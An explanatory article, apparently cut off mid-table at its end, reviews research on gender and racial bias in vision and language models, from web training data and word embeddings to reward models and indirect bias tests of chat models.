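# Social bias in vision and language models: what they inherit from web data and what visual preference training adds

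## Embeddings, preference labels and what bias means here

Social bias in vision and language models is their tendency to associate people with different things, depict them differently or rate them differently according to gender, race or another social group. The models learn from huge collections of text and captioned images, mostly from the web, that show some groups more often than others and describe them in different words. Developers of image generators often adjust the generator later, using scores from a model trained on people's choices between pictures. Researchers disagree about how much of the final system's bias comes from the web data and how much from those choices.

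### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A model represents each word, sentence or image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar items get similar lists. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes word embeddings of 300 numbers each, so each word is a point in a 300-dimensional space, near words with similar meanings.

In a simplified example, a model represents "nurse" as (2, 1, 2), "woman" as (1, 2, 2) and "man" as (2, 2, −1). The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 3 for all three lists here. For "nurse" and "woman", the products are 2, 2 and 4, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For "nurse" and "man", they are 4, 2 and −2, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. A value of 1 means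 that two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. "Nurse" is therefore closer to "woman" than to "man", even though none of the three positions stands for gender.

Association tests turn many such comparisons into one figure. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, use two sets of items for the groups (X and Y, say pictures of young and of old people) and two sets for the attributes (A and B, say pleasant and unpleasant words). For each item in X or Y they take its average cosine similarity to A and subtract its average similarity to B. Call the result s. The effect size is then

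d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A d of 0 means the two groups are equally close to the pleasant words, and a d of 0.5 means they differ by half a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare models whose similarities run on different scales. But a tiny gap in raw similarity can produce a large d if similarities vary little within each group.

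### Pretraining, generators and reward models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, is pretrained on images with their captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of its own caption, and lowers it for other captions. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, training can move the word's embedding closer to those of pictures of women. Such associations may not match the world, because how often people mention something is a poor measure of how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people mention heads far more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer.

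A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a picture from a written prompt. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides the generator into a text encoder (often CLIP's) that converts the prompt into an embedding, a core network that turns random noise into an image guided by that embedding, and a component that compresses images during training and expands the generated image at the end. The starting noise differs each time, so one prompt yields many different pictures, and whom the generator depicts has to be described by proportions across them.

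A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score. Three widely used reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, learn to predict preference labels. A preference label records which of two or more images a person chose or ranked higher. An aesthetic predictor learns from people's ratings of beauty and scores an image without using the prompt. Developers use these scores to filter data and to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs. They also use them for preference training, which changes the generator's weights, and for steering, which raises the score of a single image without changing the weights.

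### Three things called bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for several different measurements, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

Embeddings have a *skewed association* when they place a word or image closer to one social group than to another, as with "nurse" and "woman" in the toy example. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that a model trained on web text reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. The test infers associations from how quickly a person sorts words or pictures into pairs of categories.

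A *skewed representation* is an imbalance in who appears when the prompt names no group. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using gender-neutral prompts for 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. A classifier labeled 76.4% of the images as male.

A *skewed score* is a difference in a reward model's ratings of two matched images, which are made to differ mainly in the perceived gender or race of the person shown. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran sets of matched images through several reward models and found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. The order held even when the prompt contained a word like "dishonest", so the models cannot simply be matching flattering words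 to favoured faces. The matching is imperfect, as the researchers note, because earrings, facial hair or parts of the background sometimes change along with the person.

These sometimes occur together, but each can occur alone. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared association tests on English and Spanish word embeddings with the behaviour of systems that used those embeddings to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. It found that the test results did not correlate with bias in the systems' behaviour. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measurement had mostly not concerned the same bias. When they rebuilt the association tests from words in the application data, they found moderate to high correlations for some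 applications and almost none for others. An association test can therefore give reason to check a system's behaviour, but it is a weak substitute for that check.

The link between association and representation is similarly loose. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, prove that if the embedding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "woman nurse", a generator must produce nearly the same pictures for both prompts. The proof assumes that small changes in the embedding cause only small changes in the generator's behaviour, and they acknowledge that the closeness it requires is extreme. They also trained a generator from scratch on gender-balanced images, but gave it prompt embeddings in which "nurse" leaned towards women and "philosopher" towards men. The generator produced mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "philosopher", while its pictures for "person" split roughly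 evenly. This suggests that a skewed embedding alone can unbalance a generator trained on balanced images, though the experiment covered only these three prompts.

Bias in scores and bias in representation can also occur separately. A generator might draw women and men equally often for every occupation and still get lower scores for its pictures of one group. Kuchlous and colleagues found that scoring with CLIP can do this, giving a balanced generator a lower score for matching its prompts than an unbalanced one. Conversely, a generator can draw only male engineers even if the reward model is unbiased, because the reward model only rates the pictures it receives and doesn't affect them until someone uses it to train or steer the generator.

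### Yardsticks

A distribution is skewed only relative to a baseline. Smith and colleagues find that some studies compare a generator's output with equal shares, such as half women and half men, while others compare it with real-world statistics, usually on the labour force. Other studies measure whether image quality or fit to the prompt is equally good for every group, regardless of how often each group appears.

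Gupta and Brown's figures for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium show how much the choice matters. The table compares the share of women in the model's images with their share of the US workforce.

| Prompt | Women in images | Women in US workforce | Distance from equal shares | Distance from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 55% | 74% | 5 points | 19 points |
| Nurse | 58% | 87% | 8 points | 29 points |
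| Construction worker | 0% | 4% | 50 points | 4 points |
| Cleaner | 8% | 46% | 42 points | 38 points |

With a tolerance of five points, the figures for teachers match equal shares but not labour statistics, and the reverse is true for construction workers. The figures for cleaners match neither. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi that used the same tolerance and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came that close to US workforce figures. The survey criticises most studies for reporting a distance without stating how large a distance would be too large. Sample size also limits how small a tolerance can be tested. Gupta and Brown have 100 images for each occupation and model, which leaves an uncertainty of almost ten points for shares near one half.

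Labour statistics also require choices, although they look more objective, because someone has to decide how to group occupations and which country to use. The 46% for cleaners is a weighted average of janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five generators with German employment statistics. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared three generators with the US census and found Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo the furthest from it. On average, about 45% of its images would have had to show a person of another group to match the census, against 31% for each of the other two. But it drew many Asian faces, and Mucher and colleagues note that a worldwide benchmark would also contain more of these. About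 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a generator that matches this figure exactly still reproduces the exclusion behind it. Mucher and colleagues decline to say which target is right. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user declare a target, and they then measure how closely the images meet it.

Association tests mostly use a different standard, the stereotypes that people hold. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) cites common ones that link women with family and the liberal arts, and men with careers and science. Ghate and colleagues set up their tests so that a positive d means agreement with a documented human association, and 78.86% of their 3,406 results, from 131 CLIP models, are positive. Some of those results concern flowers and insects, where agreement is harmless. A negative d counts as disagreement with people, even though the two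 groups' associations still differ. The generator draws far more male nurses than the stereotype would suggest, so the nurses in the table do well by this standard but fail when compared with the workforce.

To see what a model inherited, it is most useful to compare its output with its own training data. Smith and colleagues give an example in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training set. Comparing the output with equal shares or labour statistics would not show that the generator had widened a gap already in its data. Asking people directly doesn't remove the need to choose a standard, since in *BAFIS* the standard metrics agreed only partly with users' own ratings of bias.

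### What a label of gender or race records

Nearly all of these figures depend on a person or a classifier deciding that somebody in a picture is a woman, or is Black. They therefore record perceived gender and race, which may differ from how the person identifies. Annotators for *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) could choose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". The project left out "non-binary" because nobody can tell gender identity from an image. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) similarly notes that a race label taken from a photograph captures the annotator's perception. A generated picture shows no real person, so there is no self-identified gender or race to check a classifier's label against.

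In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a study of a large web dataset, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label 648 images. Their agreement on race was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's classifier agreed with the humans almost as well, at 0.638, so most of the uncertainty comes from the categories rather than the software. The classifier gave no race label to over half of the people detected in the dataset because it judged their pictures unclear. Mucher and colleagues' two raters agreed more closely on generated portraits, at 0.786, but their agreement was much weaker for the Hispanic category.

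*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports more encouraging results for prompts that name the group, such as "a group of three Black women". Two common classifiers matched the prompted race in 95–96% of faces and the prompted gender in over 99%. This is probably an easy case, because a generator told to draw a Black woman is likely to draw someone whom most observers and classifiers would label that way. Faces from neutral prompts may not be as clear-cut.

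Errors are also more common for some people than for others. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that annotators were most likely to disagree about gender when the person was a child, had an obscured face or had features that go against gender stereotypes. Discarding disputed images therefore tends to remove people who don't fit the stereotypes, so the remaining images look more stereotyped than the original set. Some researchers measure skin tone instead of race. Nizam and Davis prefer it because it is visible in the image, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found the estimates too sensitive to lighting and shading.

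These problems don't overturn the large findings. Gupta and Brown checked 50 of their images by hand and disagreed with the classifier on two, and no plausible error rate would make an even split look like 76% men. Small differences are less reliable, especially those involving Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, because observers often disagree about how to label them.

### The two questions

Girrbach and colleagues ask how much of a model's bias comes directly from uncurated pretraining data and how much the model adds or amplifies. Answering this requires measuring both how often a concept co-occurs with each group in the data and how strongly the trained model links the two. The first measurement was long unavailable for web-scale datasets because nobody had labelled the people in the images.

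The other question is whether labels from human choices between images add patterns of their own. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) study this question for video generators in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They follow the process from the preference labels to the reward model to the generator trained with it, and compare that generator with a version that had no such training. A skewed score in a finished reward model doesn't show that the labels caused the skew. PickScore and HPS both start from CLIP, so the skew may predate the labels, and the people who supplied the labels could choose only among images from generators that were already skewed. To attribute the skew to the labels, a researcher has to show that it was absent or weaker in the model from which training began.

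## Gender and race in the images and text of the web

Any estimate of what preference labels add must start with the pretraining data. LAION-400M, the image dataset researchers have measured most closely, contains about 400 million pictures with their alt text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. Its creators collected it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers trained open versions of CLIP on it, and early Stable Diffusion models on parts of a larger successor, LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in the 376 million image-text pairs they could still download in September 2022.

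### The labelling pipeline

A detection program drew 277 million boxes around the people it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the program had boxed something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

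For gender, the researchers had three image-interpreting models label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (two out of three sufficed for some of the "mixed" ones), trained a smaller classifier on them and ran it over the whole dataset. For race, they used seven categories plus "unclear". To find enough examples of each, they searched the captions for related words, such as country names, and kept only pictures on which all three models agreed.

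The race classifier matched the consensus of three models on 87.4% of test pictures, but the test included only pictures on which those models agreed. The comparison with two human annotators is more informative, and the race classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. The gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". Most disagreements over race were among the labels White, Latino and Middle Eastern, or between East Asian and Southeast Asian, so the counts for the smaller racial groups are less certain than the counts of men and women.

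### Who appears

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up roughly 55% of the people with a clear gender label. Only 17% of the images show both. Because a caption is paired with the whole image, when an image shows only men, training links everything in its caption to men.

About 28% of all boxes show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people make up more than half of the rest. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix in CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, with a slightly larger White share.

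Whether this share is too high depends on the baseline. It is far above the White share of the world's population, but less surprising for a collection with mostly English captions. Among images with captions that name a country, the United States has the most pictures with people (603,457), closely followed by India (601,939). Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few pictures relative to their populations.

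### Crime words and sentiment in captions

Girrbach and colleagues next collected all images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "terrorist", "fraud" or "arrest". They set aside images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its usual share of the dataset. A change of +100% means the group's share was twice its usual share.

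| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. The Middle Eastern share tripled from a small base, and White people probably still appear in more of these pictures than any other group. A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a criminal, and some words on the list, such as "battery" and "warrant", also have meanings unrelated to crime. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish these cases, because it matches the whole caption to the whole picture. Similar counts for occupations and other social roles predict much of the gender bias in models trained on such data.

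A more serious concern is that the race classifier may rely on clothing and setting, as the gender classifier sometimes did. It might then label some pictures "Middle Eastern" because the scene is typical of war reporting. That would inflate the 206% figure, whereas random labelling errors would tend to shrink it.

Captions also differ in tone. The researchers scored them with VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative using a word list and some rules. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, against 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained sentiment classifier. However, captions of women scored higher on a hate-speech detector, and much of the flagged material was sexual. Part of that gap may come from the detector, whose training data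 focused on hatred of women and immigrants. Still, captions can be more positive about women on average and also include more abuse of them, which an average sentiment score would hide.

To find broader themes, Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person, then looked for topics that appeared with a group more often than expected by chance. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, and basketball and football for Black men. Pregnancy and flowers stood out for White women. The researchers take such generic topics as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. The model's own associations may have influenced these results.

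### Identity terms

Other audits start from the words that name a group. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M captions that contain terms for sexual identities and found sexual topics and activities prominent among them. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was a category of pornography. Removing sexual content before training an image generator could also remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms, so Díaz and colleagues suggest that the filtered data may also need rebalancing.

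In C4, a text collection also drawn from Common Crawl, the same researchers found about 110,000 uses of terms for old age. The words most associated with these terms included "dementia" and "degeneration", and the typical topics were medical conditions, assisted living and skin care. Díaz and colleagues present both audits as toy examples and give no accuracy figures for their classifiers, so the audits are better evidence that these associations exist than of how strong they are.

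### Gender in web text

Pronoun counts show a wider gap between men and women than the pictures do. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, reports that among English training documents containing any form of "he", "she" or "they", about 51% contain a "he" form and 28% a "she" form. Yet "female" appears in more documents than "male", possibly because writers treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when the person is a woman.

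Pronoun counts are ambiguous because some writers use "he" for a person of unknown gender. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, therefore used word embeddings trained on 630 billion words from Common Crawl. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", with lists of words for men and for women. The general words were closer to the words for men, with an effect size of 0.465. Words for women were closer to traits that people consider typical of women than to traits they consider typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both.

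The gender associated with occupations in web text can be compared with labour statistics. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" the most female at 84.8%.

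The ranking of sectors resembles the real labour market, with construction strongly male and personal care much less so, but the whole ranking is shifted towards men. Occupations in construction were on average 37 percentage points away from an even split, and those in healthcare support only one point away. Because women hold most caregiving jobs, a near-even split in healthcare support still underrepresents them.

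### Online pictures and the workforce

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of pictures with the workforce. They took 3,495 categories of people from a dictionary database, including "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour", and downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each in August 2020. Three crowd workers judged the gender of each face. The researchers then scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For text, they used word embeddings trained on Google News to place 2,986 of the categories on a similar scale, according to how close each was to words for women and for men.

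The scores for pictures and text were correlated at 0.5, but the picture scores were more extreme for both male and female categories. They also leaned further towards men on average, at 0.14 against 0.03 for text. For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match to US labour statistics, the average was 0.08 in the workforce (about 54% men) and 0.15 in the pictures (about 57.5% men).

Smaller audits of image search give similar results. Pew Research Center (2018) found that men made up 60% of the people in image results for 105 jobs, compared with 54% of the workers in those jobs. *An Image of Society* (2021) estimated that women would make up 42% of the people in search results for a field that was half women, and that people of colour would make up 16% for a field in which they were 22% of workers.

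In Pew Research Center's data, women were under-represented in 57% of the jobs and over-represented in 42%, so an average across jobs hides errors in opposite directions. An earlier study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that search results showed too few women overall and exaggerated existing stereotypes.

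Search results are an imperfect stand-in for training data because Google's ranking determines which pictures come first. *Perceptions in Pixels* notes that most audits of image search also rely on queries picked by hand, often occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues partly avoid both problems by covering every social category in their database and repeating the analysis on pictures from Wikipedia and the film site IMDb. The share of men in LAION-400M, measured without search queries, is 55%, which is also close to their figure.

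The text half of Guilbeault and colleagues' comparison is less secure. Their score for the matched occupations in Google News averages zero, which they read as neutral, while Thaler and colleagues found a heavy male lean in Dolma. The two studies used different measures as well as different sources. Guilbeault and colleagues stretched the text scale so that the most female category sits at −1 and the most male at 1, so zero need not mean that women and men appear equally often. They report that other ways of scaling gave the same result. Their experiment, in which annotators labelled pictures and written descriptions directly, is better evidence that pictures are more strongly gendered. The pictures were more gendered by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because a sentence about a doctor can leave out gender, which a photograph usually can't do.

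### Age

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos, a bias that can't be detected by counting men and women. For celebrities whose real ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia, so observers' judgments of faces can't fully explain it.

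The researchers found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. In production and services, women were the older group in every census year examined, yet Google Images showed men as older. This reversal is a clearer departure from reality than the overrepresentation of men in occupational pictures by a few percentage points. The age gap was larger for high-status occupations, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

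The same link between gender and age appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI trained on web text, categories closer to men were also closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, wrote résumés for 54 occupations in which applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names.

### Effects on viewers

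Both Guilbeault studies also tested whether such pictures change what people believe. In the 2024 experiment, 423 Americans each searched Google for 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a written description. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men.

Participants who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were 0.06 stronger, on a strength scale from 0 to 1, than either other group's. Reading descriptions made no measurable difference. The effect was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. The picture group also showed more bias than the control group on an Implicit Association Test, both immediately and three days later. The immediate difference between the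 picture and text groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the implicit results suggestive. Participants gave the explicit ratings right after each upload, so these ratings measure a short-term effect, which was small on average.

In the 2025 experiment, 459 participants guessed the typical age of people in each occupation. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. But participants chose the pictures themselves, so some may have picked a woman because they already associated the job with younger people. To account for this, the researchers compared them with control participants who believed the occupation was mostly female or mostly male. The guesses of these two control groups differed by 2.15 years, and searching for pictures widened the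 gap by 0.84 years.

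## How word statistics become associations in language models

Web text mentions men more often than women and associates each with different jobs and traits. A language model learns vectors, called embeddings, that approximately reproduce these patterns without storing the counts themselves. This is easiest to follow in word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector, because the mathematics is simple enough to trace an association back to the text.

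### From counts to vectors

Raw counts can mislead because common words turn up next to almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) therefore compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words in the text consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each word on its own. Suppose a text contains a million such pairs. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "she" in 10,000 and "he" in 20,000, and "nurse" occurs 40 times with each pronoun. By chance it would occur 10 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". Its PMI is therefore log 4, or 1.39, with "she" and log 2, or 0.69, with "he". "Nurse" is more strongly associated with "she" than with "he", although it occurs equally often with both.

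Word2vec, a popular program for making word embeddings, gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words (its context vector). For every pair of neighbours in the text, training raises the dot product of the word's vector and the neighbour's context vector, which is their cosine similarity without the division by their lengths. Each time, it also draws k random words as neighbours and lowers the dot product for those pairs. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product for each pair settles at PMI − log k, even though word2vec never calculates PMI.

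With k = 5, "nurse" appears with "she" 40 times in the example text and about 50 times in the random draws. The dot product settles at log (40/50), or −0.22, which equals 1.39 − log 5. The random draws pair "nurse" with "he" about 100 times, so that dot product settles at log (40/100), or −0.92. The gap between the pronouns is still about 0.69, because training subtracts the same constant, log 5, from every pair's value.

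Word2vec therefore factorises a huge table of shifted PMI values, compressing it into two much smaller tables of vectors. In practice the vectors are too short to reproduce every entry. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5, the result was 39% away from the theoretical optimum when each vector had 100 numbers, and 7% away when it had 1,000. The errors fall mostly on rare pairs, because training gives more weight to frequent ones.

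The formula links the word vector of "nurse" to the context vector of "she", whereas association tests compare two word vectors. Two word vectors end up close together mainly because their words appear near the same other words. For example, "she" might often appear near "her" and "mother". If "nurse" does too, both word vectors must have high dot products with the context vectors of "her" and "mother", which is easiest when the two word vectors point in similar directions. Levy and Goldberg find this intuitive but know of no formal proof.

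Shared neighbours also let an embedding pick up a stereotype that direct counts would hide. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* notes that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting such phrases would make "nurse" look like a male word, but its vector is closer to words for women.

### How much the embedding adds

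The same effect can make an association stronger than direct co-occurrence justifies. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) calculated how gendered each word would be if its vector reproduced the PMI table exactly. This depends on the logarithm of p(word | she) ÷ p(word | he), which compares how likely the word is near each pronoun. For "nurse" in the example above, the ratio is 0.004 ÷ 0.002, or 2. The researchers compared this prediction with real word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father".

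| Words | Gender association in the text | Gender association in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| "Housekeeper" | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| "Doctor" | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| "Architect" | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average strength | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, average strength | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words, average strength | 0.125 | 0.119 |

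Negative values mean that a word leans female, and the averages ignore direction. Randomly chosen neutral words became no more gendered on average, while the gender association of "nurse" grew more than fivefold. For the stereotyped words, over two-fifths of the final association was absent from direct co-occurrence. This part still came from the text, because shared neighbours are also a feature of the text. The average for the stereotyped words may be too high, however, because they were taken from analogies produced by an earlier word2vec model and were therefore already known to be strongly gendered in such models.

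A direct association can be removed afterwards. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* proposed subtracting the part of a word's vector that lies along a gender direction, such as "woman" minus "man". In the toy example from the first section, that direction is (−1, 0, 3), and removing it changes "nurse" from (2, 1, 2) to (2.4, 1, 0.8). The new vector has a dot product of 6 with both "woman" and "man".

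Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this correction is equivalent to training on text in which "woman" and "man" are interchangeable. The proof covers only the word pairs that define the direction, which they suggest may be why researchers could still sort words by gender after such a correction. Links between apparently neutral words can preserve a stereotype after its direct link to "woman" has gone. For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and gender accounts for about two-thirds of its similarity to "softball".

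### The association test

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the association test in 2017. As in the first section, s is a word's average similarity to one set of attributes minus its average similarity to the other, and d is the difference between the mean s of two groups, X and Y, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a test with pleasant and unpleasant words gives two flowers s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two insects −0.04 and 0.00. The group means are 0.08 and −0.02, a difference of 0.10. The mean of all four values is 0.03, and the values lie 0.07, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.03 from it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.0116. Dividing this sum by three, one less than the number of values, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.062. The effect size is 0.10 ÷ 0.062, or about 1.6. Dividing the sum by four instead of three would give an effect size of about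 1.9, so the choice of formula matters when the sets are small.

To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers regroup the target words at random and check how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be split equally between X and Y in six ways. The grouping in the example gives the largest difference of the six, but a random draw would pick it one time in six, so a large d from only a few words may not be statistically significant.

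Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the 2017 paper, tested word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size d = 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). The equivalent career and family test on people had given a d of 0.72, but the researchers warn against comparing the two numbers because d reflects variation between words in the first test and between people in the second.

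The vectors also contained accurate information about the labour market. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a word was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of US workers in that occupation, so the embedding ranked the occupations almost correctly. A correlation can't show whether the associations are all shifted towards men, a shift that Thaler and colleagues later found in another collection of web text.

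*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* found similar patterns in an embedding trained on Google News. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". An occupation's position between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was. The researchers also used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he". At least five of ten crowd workers considered 29 of them stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

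Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the association test systematically overestimates bias. If X and Y contain one word each, and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of values, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. They could get a result in which "door" was significantly more male than "curtain" by using the attributes "masculine" and "feminine", and one in which it was significantly more female by using "woman" and "man". They also prove that a word with no gender association in the text can still get a nonzero score if one attribute word is more common than the other.

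These objections are more serious for some tests than for others. The original tests took their words from earlier psychological studies and used at least eight per set, so the researchers had less room to choose words that would produce a particular result. The racial results are more vulnerable than the gender results, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts, while pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

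### Why chat models can pass direct tests

Chat models such as GPT-4 compute a new vector for a word each time from the surrounding text, instead of giving it one fixed vector. The statistics of the training text still shape these models because they learn to predict the next word in pretraining. If "the nurse said that" is more often followed by "she" than by "he", an accurate model must give "she" a higher probability. Developers then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, which discourages openly prejudiced answers.

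This second stage can change a model's answers to questions that are recognisably about prejudice without removing the associations behind those answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, confirmed that GPT-4 does well on direct tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 pointed this out 98% of the time instead of guessing from a stereotype. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two indirect tests.

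In the word association test, the model receives words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype plus the share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven science subjects to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for the maximum score of 1. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed stereotypes on 19 of 21 topics, and larger models tended to score higher.

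In the relative decision test, a model has to choose between people. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The eight models made stereotyped choices more than half the time on average, though the bias was weaker than in the word association test. They refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never in the word association test.

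When Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 showed much less bias. For example, it generally approved of female students studying science. A plausible reason is that a "no" would be openly sexist, and developers train models to avoid such answers. Sending Ben to the management workshop isn't objectionable in any single case, so the bias becomes visible only over many runs.

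Bai and colleagues also suggest that the second stage of training may strengthen these biases, because people often give their judgments by comparing two answers. Their experiment can't test this, because all eight models had already been through such training and there were no earlier versions to compare them with.

### Reasoning and newer models

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test with and without reasoning. It used the 15 topics that had previously shown consistent bias and ran each one 50 times for each model in each condition.

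| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
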